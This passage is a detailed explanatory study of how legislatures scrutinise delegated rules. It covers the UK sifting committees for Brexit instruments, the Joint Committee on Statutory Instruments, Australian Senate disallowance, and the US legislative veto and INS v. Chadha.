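Requiring Parliament's approval takes up time even when no one objects to a rule. The government needed many instruments approved before the date first set for Brexit, 29 March 2019. That February, 118 Commons debates of up to 90 minutes each still had to be scheduled, according to the Hansard Society's article *In the rush to prepare for Brexit parliamentary scrutiny will suffer*. Even after the government cancelled a week's recess, MPs needed to hold about 24 debates a week to finish in time. Time is short in the Lords too, where the committee that proposed extra Tuesday sittings in 2026 also wanted to limit most chamber debates on delegated rules to 60 minutes, according to Hansard.

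The median Commons debate on an affirmative instrument lasts 20 minutes, and most end well before these time limits. Lord Norton of Louth, a peer and constitutional scholar, told the Lords that committees of MPs rarely sat for more than 30 minutes and that one had finished in 11 (Hansard, *Parliamentary Proceedings*, 2017). Such short debates look like a formality when the result is already certain.

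Requiring Parliament's approval may still be worthwhile. The minister has to explain the rule in public and answer questions on the record. The opposition gets a hearing without asking the government for time, and the people affected know when to send their objections to members. A draft is also easier to correct than a rule already in force.

Vangimalla and West reply that the guarantee often covers the wrong rules, since MPs have to debate drafts that nobody disputes but struggle to get time for the negative instruments that worry their constituents. They are probably right about most affirmative instruments, because a twenty-minute debate on an uncontroversial draft achieves little.

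The guarantee of a vote matters more when ministers are unsure they would win. In July 2015 the government withdrew a draft order that would have relaxed the ban on hunting with dogs, reportedly because it feared losing in the Commons after the Scottish National Party said it was opposed. Under the negative procedure, ministers could have signed the order, and its opponents would have had to wait for a debate. Because the order needed Parliament's approval, ministers had to win a vote or give it up. No list of refusals includes that order, so the number of refusals understates the effect of requiring approval, though nobody knows by how much.

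## United Kingdom: committees that sort Brexit rules by importance

The parent Act normally specifies whether a delegated rule needs Parliament's approval. For many of the rules that prepared the UK to leave the European Union, ministers decided this case by case, and a committee in each House checked their decisions.

The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 kept EU law in force in the UK as "retained EU law", but much of it could not work as written. For example, the EU's food-labelling regulation lets the European Commission update its annexes, but the Commission would have no authority over a British version after Brexit. The Act let ministers correct such faults by delegated rule. In late 2018, the UK Parliament reported the government's estimate that it might need 800 to 1,000 of these rules. Brexit was then due on 29 March 2019. MPs struggled to fit in the debates they already had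 to hold that spring, so they could not have voted on every correction.

### How the sift works

Parliament must vote on some rules whatever the minister prefers. The Hansard Society's *EU (Withdrawal) Act SIs* lists four kinds: those that give a UK authority an EU body's power to make law, that deal with fees for a UK authority's work, that create or widen a criminal offence, or that create or amend a power to legislate. A rule that passed the Commission's power to make law on food labels to a UK minister would therefore need Parliament's approval.

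For other corrections, the minister can propose the negative procedure, under which a rule stands unless either House annuls it. The minister lays a draft with an explanation, and a committee in each House has ten sitting days to examine it. MPs set up the European Statutory Instruments Committee to do this in the Commons in July 2018. The Lords gave the job to their Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which already examined the policy of all instruments. Either committee can recommend an "upgrade" to the affirmative procedure, which requires both Houses to approve the rule.

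A minister who accepts the recommendation withdraws the proposal and lays the rule again as a draft for approval. A minister who refuses has to explain why in a written statement, and can then sign the rule under the negative procedure. According to UK Parliament's *Statutory instrument can be laid under the negative procedure*, the rule can also go ahead if both committees let the ten days run out. The sift is a short objection window before the ordinary forty-day one, but in the sift the committees can only advise.

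Some peers had wanted the committees to have the final say. According to the Heritage Alliance, the Lords committee on delegated powers proposed giving committees ten days to overturn the minister's choice. Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons, proposed an amendment to make the recommendations binding, as they already were for similar powers under three Acts passed between 2006 and 2011. The Lords agreed to it, but MPs took it out. The Hansard Society, whose chair had supported the amendment, called the sift "toothless" and thought little except the risk of a political row would stop ministers from ignoring it.

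### What the committees looked for

The Lords committee started from its existing test for picking out instruments for the House's attention, which is whether a rule is "politically or legally important", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee will be able to force scrutiny of secondary legislation*. Under a standing order of February 2025, the Commons committee checks whether the draft contains anything that by law must go to a vote, and whether it "otherwise appears to make an inappropriate use of the negative procedure".

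The second test depends almost entirely on the members' judgment. In principle they judge only the procedure, not the policy, but they cannot decide whether a rule deserves a debate without looking at what it does.

The Lords committee split into two groups to handle the volume of Brexit rules. Lord Trefgarne, who chaired one of them, told PoliticsHome, a political news site, that they would manage "even if I have to stay up a bit later on Sunday evenings".

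### The record of the two committees

The Commons committee recommended the affirmative procedure for 57 proposals and agreed to the negative procedure for 279, according to UK Parliament's lists *European Statutory Instruments Committee (ESIC) recommended the instrument should follow the affirmative* and *European Statutory Instruments Committee (ESIC) agreed that the instrument should follow the* negative procedure. The Lords committee recommended the affirmative procedure for 53 and agreed to the negative procedure for 303, according to UK Parliament's *Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) recommended the instrument should follow the affirmative* and *Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) agreed the instrument should follow the negative*. The Lords total is higher mainly because peers kept sifting after the Commons committee closed in 2024.

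| | Commons committee | Lords committee |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades recommended | 57 | 53 |
| Proposals left under the negative procedure | 279 | 303 |
| Share upgraded | 17% | 15% |
| Upgrades that only this committee recommended | 28 | 24 |

About three-quarters of the upgrades came between September 2018 and March 2019. On 11 December 2018 alone the Commons committee recommended seven.

The committees chose similar numbers of rules but often different ones. Comparing the lists by name gives 81 instruments that at least one committee wanted to upgrade, but only 29 that both did. Two committees picking at random would have agreed on about nine, so they shared some idea of importance. But either committee working alone would have missed about a third of the 81.

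The committees' choices differed partly by subject. The Lords committee alone chose nine instruments on transport and four on energy, while only the Commons committee chose the four on coordinating social security with other countries and one on trade in cat and dog fur. In other cases the members disagreed about the same instrument. On 26 January 2021 both committees considered regulations on the composition and labelling of food and wine, and the Lords committee recommended a vote while the Commons committee decided the rule did not need one. Because a recommendation from one committee was enough for a vote, these disagreements led to more votes.

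Ministers seem to have accepted every recommendation. By mid-November 2018 they had accepted six of the Commons committee's first 11 and four of the Lords committee's first six, and had not yet answered the rest. In June 2019 the chair of the Lords committee told peers that the government had accepted all the committee's recommendations "without exception" (*Preparing Legislation for Parliament (Constitution Committee Report) Debate*, 2019, on Parallel Parliament, which republishes Hansard). UK Parliament's *SLSC Sifting of proposed negatives* (2020), which the Lords committee has updated since 2023, reports that no minister has ever rejected an upgrade. UK Parliament's *Ministerial statement of disagreement with sifting recommendation*, which would list any refusals announced in the Lords, is empty.

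The Hansard Society's fear that ministers would ignore the committees' non-binding advice did not come true. The most likely reason is that agreeing was easier than refusing. A minister who refused had to defend the decision in public, while one who agreed usually faced only a short debate and a vote that the government expected to win. Ministers might have resisted more if an upgrade had put their rules at real risk. The record is therefore little evidence of whether advisory committees could stop a rule that a government badly wanted.

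### The urgent route

The 2018 Act also lets ministers skip the sift when they consider a rule urgent. They can use the made affirmative procedure, which gives them 28 days to win Parliament's approval. Or they can use the negative procedure without first showing the committees a proposal, and no vote is then required. Ministers must publish a statement explaining the urgency, but no committee can overrule them.

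Ministers had said they expected to use the first of these routes very rarely. According to the Hansard Society's *Scrutiny of Statutory Instruments in the spotlight following Supreme Court judgement*, they used it 22 times between 22 January and 19 July 2019. From 4 September to early October, with the UK due to leave the EU on 31 October, they laid 24 more Brexit instruments. Twelve of these took the urgent route, and none of the 24 was a new proposal for the sifting committees. MPs were due to vote on nine urgent rules on 7 October, the same day a committee was due to debate them.

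One of the urgent rules concerned trade in animals. In June, ministers had laid an earlier version before Parliament as a draft that could not become law without approval. In September, before either House had debated the draft, they withdrew it and signed a replacement that took effect immediately. Parliament would still vote on the replacement, but the rule would be law in the meantime.

The urgent route also came up in the Supreme Court case over the government's decision to suspend Parliament that autumn. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, argued that a long suspension would push ministers to use urgent rules, depriving Parliament of the special controls in the 2018 Act. The court ruled on 24 September that the suspension was unlawful. Lady Hale, its president, pointed out that the memorandum the government relied on did not discuss how the suspension would affect scrutiny of Brexit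 rules. The Hansard Society thought the judges had clearly found the charity's argument compelling.

The sift therefore gave the least protection when ministers were most pressed for time. The Hansard Society predicted in 2018 that ministers might bypass the committees entirely in the weeks before Brexit. This was not yet true in March 2019, when the committees were still recommending upgrades, but it was close to true by September.

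### Sifting since 2023

The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 let ministers revoke or replace much of the EU law that the UK had kept, now called "assimilated law". The Act uses the same sift, with the same ten-sitting-day period, and the Lords committee decided to apply the same criteria.

By then there was much less to sift. After March 2021 the Commons committee upgraded only two proposals, one on licences for lorry operators and one on data protection, and left about forty alone. This may be because ministers had learned which rules the committees would pick out and sent those straight to a vote, or because the contentious corrections were already law; the counts fit either explanation.

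The Commons committee ceased to exist when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 general election. MPs did not replace it until 11 February 2025, when they gave its work to the departmental select committees, each of which examines proposals from the government department it follows. In the debate, Lucy Powell, the Leader of the House, said that a separate committee would not be value for money. She said the old committee had once considered about 50 instruments a session, but only 11 in the last session before the election (Parallel Parliament, *Scrutiny of European Statutory Instruments*, 2025).

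Few MPs seem to have known what the committee did. The MPs who opened the debate spoke mostly about the European Scrutiny Committee, a different body that examined EU law, and Powell had to explain that the motion did not concern that committee.

Powell also told MPs that every such instrument had gone to a vote while the Commons had no committee. This seems inconsistent with Parliament's list, which records that the Lords committee agreed in July and October 2024 that two proposals could follow the negative procedure. The lack of a Commons committee would not have stopped ministers from going ahead without a vote, though they may have chosen to hold one.

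The sift was still running in the spring of 2026. Between 27 January and 10 March the Lords committee cleared 11 proposals, on subjects such as firearms, airport noise and human trafficking. It lists no upgrades after October 2023. The Commons arrangement is temporary because the standing order lapses when ministers' powers to make these rules expire.

### Did an upgrade change the rules?

As far as the records show, Parliament has refused no draft since the sift began, upgraded or not.

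Changes to the wording are harder to trace. A minister who accepted an upgrade had to lay the rule a second time, and could easily have corrected it before doing so. But Parliament's lists record only which procedure each rule followed, and the acceptance figures don't show whether the text changed, because a minister can agree to a debate without agreeing to change the rule. To find out whether ministers changed anything of substance, someone would have to compare the text of each proposal with the later draft.

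An upgrade guaranteed a debate, though usually a short one. The Hansard Society had warned that the sift would only move rules from one unsatisfactory procedure to another, and this criticism has held up well.

The Society also noticed that in the Commons, rules that ministers sent straight to a vote skipped the sift, while rules that the committee upgraded came with a published report that MPs could use in the debate. MPs could therefore be less prepared to debate the rules that ministers thought important than the ones ministers had tried to pass without a vote.

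The sift was much better at finding rules that somebody thought worth discussing than MPs were when left to notice instruments for themselves. Its two committees picked out nearly a quarter of the roughly 340 proposals that both considered, while MPs prayed against only a few percent of instruments. The comparison is rough, because Brexit rules were more contentious than most and a committee can recommend a debate more easily than an MP can obtain one. Still, much of the difference probably comes from giving named people the job of reading every proposal by a deadline. An upgraded rule then went to an ordinary Delegated Legislation Committee, whose members had no such duty to study it.

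## Committees that test rules against legal criteria: Westminster and the Australian Senate

The sifting committees chose which Brexit rules deserved a vote. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, also at Westminster, checks whether rules are lawful and properly written, without judging their policy. This is called technical scrutiny. The committee covers nearly all rules, however minor, but can only report what it finds. The Australian Senate has a committee with much the same job, but its chair can give a notice that ends a rule unless someone deals with the matter in time.

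### Nine grounds for a report

In April 2026 the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments had seven MPs and seven peers. Its chair, Sir Bernard Jenkin, was a Conservative, although Labour was in government. The committee meets weekly when Parliament is sitting and examines even instruments that ministers don't have to lay before Parliament, such as the orders that bring parts of an Act into force. It does not examine local instruments that aren't laid before Parliament, most of which are short-lived. Ministers and officials have made at least 300 of these local instruments since October 2024 to ban flying temporarily.

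Lawyers known as counsel advise the members. The Commons gave an earlier version of the committee the help of the Speaker's counsel (Hansard, 1968). When counsel find a small and obvious mistake, they write to the department, which can usually fix it with a correction slip. For anything more serious, the committee asks questions, and its 1974 terms of reference (UK Parliament) require it to hear the department's explanation before it reports an instrument to both Houses.

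The terms now list nine grounds for a report. The committee would report the sugar rule if the Food Labels Act covered only sugar and the minister had added salt, because the minister's legal power to do so would be in doubt (lawyers call this "doubt as to vires"). It would also report a rule that fined shops for packets sold before the rule existed, unless the Act expressly allowed that, a rule that left unclear whether the shop or the manufacturer had to print the label, or one that the minister had taken months to publish without a good reason. Two of the grounds are closer to warnings than to faults. They apply when a rule charges people money or when its parent Act protects it from challenge in the courts. The last ground covers anything else about a rule that "does not go to its merits or the policy behind it", so the committee couldn't object that sugar labels are a waste of money.

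In the 2024–26 session the committee examined 1,324 instruments and reported 138, about 10%. Some had more than one fault.

| Ground | Times cited, 2024–26 |
|---|---|
| Failure to follow proper legislative practice | 52 |
| Defective drafting | 49 |
| Meaning needs explanation | 26 |
| Doubt about the legal power | 21 |
| Unusual or unexpected use of the power | 4 |
| Unjustifiable delay | 3 |
| Retrospective effect | 1 |

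The most common complaint, about legislative practice, is not listed separately in the terms of reference, so the committee presumably brings it under the last ground. The committee also warns that a report asking for an explanation need not imply any fault. Without the 18 instruments it reported only to ask for an explanation, the total falls to 120, or 9%. The rate seems fairly typical. By early February 2026, UK Parliament's *Considered by the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments (JCSI)* listed 5,836 instruments, and UK Parliament's *Not drawn to the special attention of the Houses* listed 5,085 that had raised no concerns. The other instruments, about one in eight, may include some with no result recorded yet.

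The share of instruments the committee reported varied widely by department. It reported 4 of the Treasury's 140 and none of the tax authority's 18, but 19 of the Ministry of Justice's 95 and 8 of the Ministry of Defence's 22.

### A backdated order on ministers' pay

Nearly all the instruments that the committee reported were negative ones or had no parliamentary procedure. Departments routinely send drafts that need Parliament's approval to the committee's counsel, and can correct mistakes before laying the drafts. The committee says it is unusual to report such a draft afterwards. In 2024–26 it did so once, for a Cabinet Office draft order to amend the Ministerial and other Salaries Act 1975, which governs the pay of ministers and some other office-holders.

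The ground was "purported retrospective effect". Parliament can backdate a change in the law by passing an Act, but a minister can backdate a rule only if the parent Act expressly allows it. Suppose an order signed in March raises a salary from the previous April. For those eleven months the law in force set the lower figure, so unless the 1975 Act let ministers backdate the raise, the extra pay would have no legal basis. The committee had to decide only whether the Act allowed backdating, not whether ministers deserved the money.

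The committee could not stop the order, but it reported to both Houses, which had to approve the draft, that ministers might be claiming a power they did not have. In 1996 the Study of Parliament Group noted that the committee's work had no direct effect on an instrument's progress through the Commons, whereas a standing order in the Lords prevented a vote on an affirmative instrument until the committee had reported.

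A report has even less force against a rule that a minister has already signed. The committee doubted the legal power behind 21 instruments in that session, and those in force stayed law unless a minister revoked them or someone successfully challenged them in court. An MP who read the report could table a motion to annul the instrument, but would probably not get a debate.

So any correction depends on the department. The committee publishes the department's written answer with each report, but its yearly returns do not record how many reported instruments ministers later amended. The list of reported instruments offers only limited evidence of correction, some of it discouraging. The committee reported amendments to the Parole Board's rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026, twice for defective drafting and twice for poor legislative practice. In 2025 it doubted whether there was legal power to make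 an order letting LTE Group, an education provider, award degrees. It then reported a second order about the same provider, apparently an attempt to correct the first, for poor legislative practice.

The committee has started publishing figures for each department, which it says is not meant to "name and shame" anyone. In July 2026 the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments reported ministers' reply from June, which said that departments had reviewed their checks and had variously revised procedures, updated training or involved more senior officials. The reply gave no figures and mentioned no particular instrument, so it is too early to say whether the faults will become rarer.

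### How Australia reversed the default

The Australian system grew out of a dispute that the Senate lost. In 1931 James Scullin's Labor government, which lacked a Senate majority, made regulations under the Transport Workers Act. The Senate disallowed them, and ministers promptly made them again. Senators asked the Governor-General to refuse any more regulations that were the same in substance, but he replied that he could not. Parliament of Australia's *Delegated legislation, scrutiny and disallowance*, a chapter of the Senate's manual of procedure, reports that in 1932 the Senate set up a standing committee to check regulations, and Parliament barred ministers from remaking a disallowed regulation for six months. Five years later, after the Labor MP Maurice Blackburn pointed out how easily a government could avoid a motion to disallow, Parliament added the rule that a regulation falls if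 the motion against it is left unresolved.

These rules are now in the Legislation Act 2003. Section 42 sets the two periods of 15 sitting days, one for giving notice and one for settling the motion. Any member of either chamber may give notice, but in practice a senator usually does, according to Parliament of Australia. It also notes that some Acts set different periods.

Once a senator has given notice of a motion against a rule, the government can keep the rule only by finding time for a vote and winning it. In 1992 a senator scheduled a motion against regulations on political broadcasting for the day he expected the government to publish its legal advice. The government never published it, time ran out and the regulations fell without a vote. Regulations that the Senate's scrutiny committee had challenged fell the same way in March 2022. The last day for a vote was a sitting day the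 Senate had added to mark the death of a senator, and ministers accepted the loss without asking for a division.

Other provisions stop governments from avoiding a challenge by letting the deadline pass. If an election ends the Parliament before senators have settled a motion, the law treats the instrument as newly tabled when the next Parliament meets, and a senator can start again. In February 2019, senators gave notice of a motion against regulations on casual workers' pay. The notice lapsed when the session ended in April, and senators gave it again in September but lost the vote five days later. A minister also cannot delay the process by withholding the text. In July 2014, when a minister seemed likely to delay tabling new regulations on financial advice, the Senate had an opposition senator table them.

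Section 48 bars for six months the reissue of any instrument "the same in substance" as a disallowed one, and an instrument made in breach of the bar has no effect. Under the shorter bans in sections 46 and 47, ministers cannot normally remake an instrument until a week after both chambers have received it, or while a motion to disallow it is pending. Parliament added these shorter bans in 1988, after the committee noticed that a government could defeat the procedure by repeatedly repealing and remaking the same rule.

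The strength of the bar depends on what counts as the same. In 1943 the High Court, Australia's highest court, interpreted "the same" broadly, to cover any regulation with largely the same effect. In 2015 the Senate disallowed a rise in court fees, and within six months ministers introduced another that differed by 5 dollars. A single Federal Court judge upheld it, ruling that the bar applies only to an instrument identical in substance or legal effect to the old one, and an appeal did not go ahead. That reading makes the bar weak, because almost any change to a figure might avoid it. The Senate still blocked the increase by disallowing the second version on 11 August 2015.

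Waiting for the bar to expire is a surer way around it, but slower. The Senate disallowed some aviation security regulations in September 2009, and ministers remade them once the six months were up. The Senate disallowed them again in June 2010. Reaching an agreement with senators works better. After the Senate rejected a change to the Murray–Darling Basin Plan in February 2018, the government negotiated, and in June the Senate passed a resolution that let the government make the change before the six months were up.

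### Protective notices and promises

The Senate's committee has six members, three from the government side and three who belong to other parties or are independents. A government senator chairs it, and a law professor advises it. Since 2019 its four original tests have grown to thirteen. They include the legal tests familiar from Westminster, and tests of whether the rule-maker consulted the people affected, whether the explanatory statement published with the rule is clear, and whether the rule intrudes too far on personal rights.

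The committee usually asks officials about a problem first, and goes to the minister if the problem is serious or the officials cannot settle it. If the first 15 sitting days are running out, the chair gives notice of a motion to disallow. Senators call this a protective notice because it preserves the Senate's power to disallow the rule while the committee waits for an answer. The minister then has 15 more sitting days to satisfy the committee or win a vote. Ministers often reply with an undertaking, which is a promise to change the rule or the material published with it, and the chair withdraws the notice.

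The committee set out the results in the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments examined | 1,885 | 1,500 |
| Share that raised a concern | 19% | 23% |
| Protective notices | 14 | 9 |
| Undertakings given | 81 | 93 |
| Share carried out in the same year | 48% | 70% |

In 2024 the committee gave nine notices formally threatening disallowance, affecting fewer than 1% of the 1,279 instruments that the Senate could have disallowed. The chair withdrew all nine, ending in 2025 with the notice against rules on vaping products. The committee also obtained 93 promises, but 85 were to improve an explanatory statement and only seven were to amend or revoke an instrument. Better explanations help people who have to obey a rule and courts that interpret it, but they don't change the rule. The committee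 also raised matters that no promise would resolve, such as spending that ministers had authorised by instrument, and only pointed these out to the Senate.

An undertaking lets a rule keep operating while the minister corrects it, but it also leaves an admitted fault in force until then. The committee complained in the 1970s and again in the 1980s that ministers were slow, and in the 1980s it warned that delay could undermine the trust on which the arrangement depends. Since August 2024 it has published a list of undertakings more than 90 days old and written to those responsible. This may partly explain the improvement on 2023, although the list had been running for only a few months.

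### What the Senate actually disallows

The committee's figures cover only its own notices. Other senators' motions are often about policy, and these are the ones ministers lose. The Senate's manual gives no total, but its examples include ten disallowances between September 2014 and March 2022, counting those that happened because time ran out. The disallowed instruments included regulations abolishing some classes of visa, the financial advice regulations and both increases in court fees. Ministers had already repealed two of the ten, and senators used the procedure to stop ministers remaking them.

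Roughly 12,000 disallowable instruments came before the Senate in about the same period, so at least one in 1,200 was disallowed. The true rate is probably higher, since the manual did not need to list every disallowance. Even this minimum is about fifteen times the British rate for negative instruments between 1997 and early 2016.

Australian governments usually lack a majority in the Senate, and this probably matters more than the reversed default. A government with a majority can always call the vote and win it. Blackburn argued in 1930 that the lower house would never do this work well, because MPs there would treat a motion against a regulation as a vote of confidence in the ministers who made it, whereas no government depends on the Senate to stay in office. Senators are also elected, so they have less reason than British peers to hold back from rejecting regulations.

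New Zealand offers a rough test, because it has a similar default and only one chamber. Under the Legislation Act 2019 (text on NZLII, a legal database), a rule is disallowed if a member of the committee that reviews such rules gives notice of a motion against it and the House has not settled the motion by the 21st sitting day afterwards. No Right Turn (2013), a political blog, reported that the House did not disallow any rule under the original 1989 Act until March 2013. One country is not much evidence, and only committee members' motions trigger the deadline, but a reversed default seems to achieve little where the government can count on winning the vote.

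Australian ministers can sometimes avoid a Senate veto. In 1996 a new government wanted to remove its predecessor's regulations. Repealing them would have required new regulations, which the Senate could have disallowed, so the government used its majority in the lower house to disallow the old ones there. The Senate passed a motion condemning this. Some instruments are exempt from disallowance altogether. In 2024 there were 221 of these, 15% of the total, and the committee thought 97 of them did not meet its standards for exemption.

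The power to strike out a single provision also has limits. In 1990 a senator dropped a motion against some human rights regulations because he could not separate the parts he disliked from the rest. In 2009 senators found that disallowing one item in a table of medical rebates would leave patients with no rebate for that treatment, rather than restore the earlier one.

### What legal tests leave out

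Critics can fairly say that technical scrutiny ignores most of what people argue about. When peers delayed the cut in tax credits in 2015, drafting was not the main complaint. A technical committee could ask whether ministers had the power to make the cut, but not whether low-paid families should bear it. Such a committee will pass a bad rule without comment if the rule is lawful, clear and made on time. Members who see that a rule has cleared scrutiny may also assume that someone has considered whether it is sensible.

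Politicians from rival parties can agree about legality even when they could not agree about policy. The Australian committee decided in 1933 that questions of government policy were outside its remit, and the Senate's manual attributes the committee's high reputation to this restriction and to its long existence. The Senate has never rejected the committee's recommendation to disallow an instrument. Gordon Reid, a professor who assessed the committee's first half-century, found that it had been bipartisan throughout and had worked at the same pace whichever party was in power. The manual is the Senate's own account, so it probably favours the committee, but the Senate's record of accepting its recommendations is hard to explain if senators saw it as partisan.

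This explains well why technical committees last, but not who should examine the policy. At Westminster, nobody in the Commons examines the policy of many instruments.

The line between law and policy is also less firm than the reply assumes. One of the Australian tests is whether a rule contains something that ought to be in an Act, such as a heavy criminal penalty or an important part of a regulatory scheme. Another is whether it gives officials too much discretion, or lets a computer make decisions that call for judgment. These tests concern how much power ministers should have. The committee applies them even to provisions that reflect government policy, and in 2024 it raised the first test with ministers nine times.

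Australian senators can also use the committee's work to challenge a rule on policy grounds. A chair who wants to withdraw a protective notice must announce it first, and any other senator may then take over the notice, even if the deadline for a new one has passed. Senators have done this many times, and the latest example in the manual is from November 2021. Once the committee has settled its legal complaint with the minister, a senator who thinks the rule is wrong can therefore keep the motion going and force the government to win a vote.

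## The legislative veto in the United States and INS v. Chadha

Either chamber of the Australian Parliament can strike out a regulation without the government's consent. The US Congress gave itself similar powers over many executive decisions from 1932 onward, but the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 1983. Congress has kept writing such powers into law, and agencies often respect them.

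### Power with strings attached

The idea of the legislative veto came from President Herbert Hoover, who wanted to merge and reorganise federal agencies but expected Congress to ignore or rewrite any bill that did so. In 1929 he suggested that Congress let him act alone while keeping the right to object itself. Fisher (1993) gives a detailed account in *The Legislative Veto*. The Economy Act of 1932 let the president reorganise agencies by executive order. Each order would take effect after sixty days unless either chamber passed a resolution against all or part of it.

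These terms suited Hoover, because opponents could not amend an order or block it with prolonged debate, and needed a majority to reject it. But he issued his eleven orders only in December 1932, after losing the election, and in January the House of Representatives rejected them all. Five days later he vetoed a bill that would have given a committee of Congress the final say on large tax refunds. He attached an opinion from his attorney general, who also doubted that the one-chamber veto was constitutional.

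Congress let Franklin Roosevelt reorganise agencies for two years without any veto. In 1937 he asked for the authority again and offered Congress only the right to object by joint resolution, which a president can veto. Members of the House refused, because Congress would have given the power away by a simple majority but needed two-thirds of both chambers to take it back. In 1939 the two sides settled on a veto that required both chambers, and in 1949 Congress let either chamber block a plan alone.

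Some statutes let one chamber of Congress veto an agency's decision, some required both chambers to act, and some gave the power to a committee. There was also a "one-and-a-half house veto", which applied to the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1982. One chamber could block the commission's rule unless the other chamber defended the rule. A Federal Trade Commission rule, by contrast, stood unless both chambers voted against it.

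By 1975 Congress had written 295 of these procedures into 196 statutes, according to a count quoted in the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It had enacted more than half of them since 1970, while fighting presidents over war, spending and emergency powers. Presidents sometimes objected, especially to vetoes by committees, but they usually signed the bills because they wanted the powers the bills gave them.

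### How often Congress used its vetoes

Congress blocked 23 of the 115 reorganisation plans that presidents submitted, a far higher share than any British or Australian figure for delegated rules. But there were few such plans, and each one threatened an agency that probably had supporters in Congress, so members were likely to notice them.

Justice Byron White's dissent in *Chadha* reprints a list of 55 statutes with one-chamber or two-chamber vetoes, 16 of which concern rulemaking, on subjects from pesticides to election spending. None of the justices counted how many agency rules Congress had vetoed, but Congress did use some of these powers. In 1980 the House blocked a rule on natural gas prices, and in 1982 both chambers blocked a Federal Trade Commission rule that would have made used-car dealers tell buyers about known defects.

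Such vetoes can have stopped only a tiny share of all rules. In *Legislative Veto* (1981), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Catherine England estimated that federal agencies adopted about 9,000 rules and regulations in an average year. Even ten vetoes a year would have stopped only one rule in 900. The share would be higher among the rules Congress could veto, which were a minority.

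It is much harder to tell whether agencies wrote different rules because they feared a veto. When an agency softens a rule to avoid a veto, there is no vote to count. White argued that the veto had become a central means of holding agencies to account, but his evidence was mostly the number of statutes that included it. That number shows how much members of Congress valued the veto, but it is weak evidence of how the veto affected the rules.

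### Six names out of 340

The case that ended the legislative veto concerned an immigrant's deportation, not rulemaking. Before 1940, Congress usually had to pass a private Act to let a deportable immigrant stay. In 1940 it let the attorney general suspend deportations, subject to a veto by both chambers. In 1948 Congress began requiring its own approval for every suspension. Within a year the House Judiciary Committee called this "not workable" and complained that it would interfere with the House's legislative work. In 1952 Congress went back to letting many suspensions stand unless they were vetoed within a set period, because approving each one took too much of its members' time.

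Jagdish Rai Chadha came from Kenya, held a British passport and entered the US on a student visa in 1966. The visa expired in 1972. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he met the legal requirements of seven years' residence, good character and extreme hardship if deported. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) reported this to Congress, as the law required. Either chamber could reverse the decision until the end of Congress's next session, which for Chadha was 19 December 1975.

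On 12 December Joshua Eilberg, who chaired the House subcommittee on immigration, introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people. He said the committee had reviewed 340 cases and found that these six did not meet the legal tests, particularly the one on hardship. The House passed the resolution on 16 December without debate or a recorded vote, and before it was printed. Members may not have understood what they were voting for. When Eilberg presented a similar resolution a year earlier, a colleague asked whether it simply confirmed what the attorney general intended, and Eilberg told him that it did, although it actually overruled the attorney general.

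An immigration judge then ordered Chadha to leave the country. Chadha argued that the veto was unconstitutional, and the INS agreed with him, although it would still have deported him if the courts had not intervened. The House and the Senate therefore sent their own lawyers to defend the veto. A federal appeals court ruled for Chadha in 1980. The Supreme Court heard the case twice and ruled for him by seven votes to two on 23 June 1983.

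### The majority's argument

Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six of the seven, began with how the US Constitution requires Congress to make law. Both chambers must pass the same text (bicameralism) and send it to the president (presentment). Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The framers wanted these steps to slow Congress down and to stop one chamber, or one faction, from imposing its will.

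Burger then had to show that the House was making law when it voted on Chadha, because a single chamber can do many things alone, such as setting its own rules of procedure. He asked whether the vote had "the purpose and effect of altering the legal rights, duties, and relations" of people outside Congress. It did, since Chadha could stay in the country before the vote and had to leave after it.

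He gave two further reasons. Without the veto clause, Congress could have forced the attorney general to deport Chadha only by passing a law, if at all, so the vote took the place of a law. The Constitution also lists the cases in which one chamber may act alone with binding force, such as the House impeaching officials and the Senate approving treaties, and a veto over the executive is not among them.

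One objection is that agencies alter people's legal rights every day without a vote in either chamber. Burger answered that an agency acts under a statute that both chambers passed and must stay within its limits. Congress, he wrote, must "abide by its delegation of authority until that delegation is legislatively altered or revoked".

The Court struck out the veto but left in place the attorney general's power to suspend deportations, which Congress had never agreed to give without a check. Justice William Rehnquist dissented from the decision to keep that power. He argued that Congress had repeatedly refused to give the attorney general the final say, so if the veto fell, the power should fall too.

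### Powell's narrower ground and White's dissent

Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win, but worried that Burger's reasoning would invalidate every legislative veto. He would have ruled only that the House had done a court's job by judging whether six named people met a legal test, without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. That ruling would have stopped Congress from using vetoes against individuals but left open whether it could veto general rules. White also thought it irresponsible to strike down a whole class of statutes based on one atypical case.

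White argued mainly that, without the veto, Congress would have to either write laws detailed enough to cover every circumstance, which he thought hopeless, or hand its power to agencies without a check. He saw the veto as a condition that presidents accepted in return for broad powers. By his count, the Court had struck down provisions in more laws in one day than in its whole earlier history.

White also attacked Burger's logic. The Court had long allowed Congress to let agencies write rules with the force of law, and neither chamber has to vote on those rules. It had even upheld a statute under which limits on crop marketing took effect only if enough of the affected farmers voted for them. If Congress could give lawmaking power to officials and farmers, White saw no reason it could not keep a check on that power.

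White and Burger disagreed most sharply about what the law was before the House voted. Burger thought Chadha already had permission to stay and the House took it away. White thought Chadha was still deportable, because the attorney general had only proposed to let him stay. The proposal would become final only if neither chamber vetoed it, so a veto left the law unchanged. The same question arises with the sugar rule. If shops are already printing the new labels when one chamber blocks the rule, the vote changes what they have to do, and Burger's description fits. If the rule has not yet taken effect, shops go on as before, and White's description seems better.

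But White's account treats silence as approval. The appeals court had objected that a failure to act "could equally imply endorsement, acquiescence, passivity, indecision, or indifference". White replied that this was a complaint about the wisdom of the veto, since the Constitution doesn't guarantee that legislators will read what they vote on. This is a fair answer as constitutional law, but Congress later took the appeals court's view of silence in the Congressional Review Act.

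### The ruling reaches agency rules

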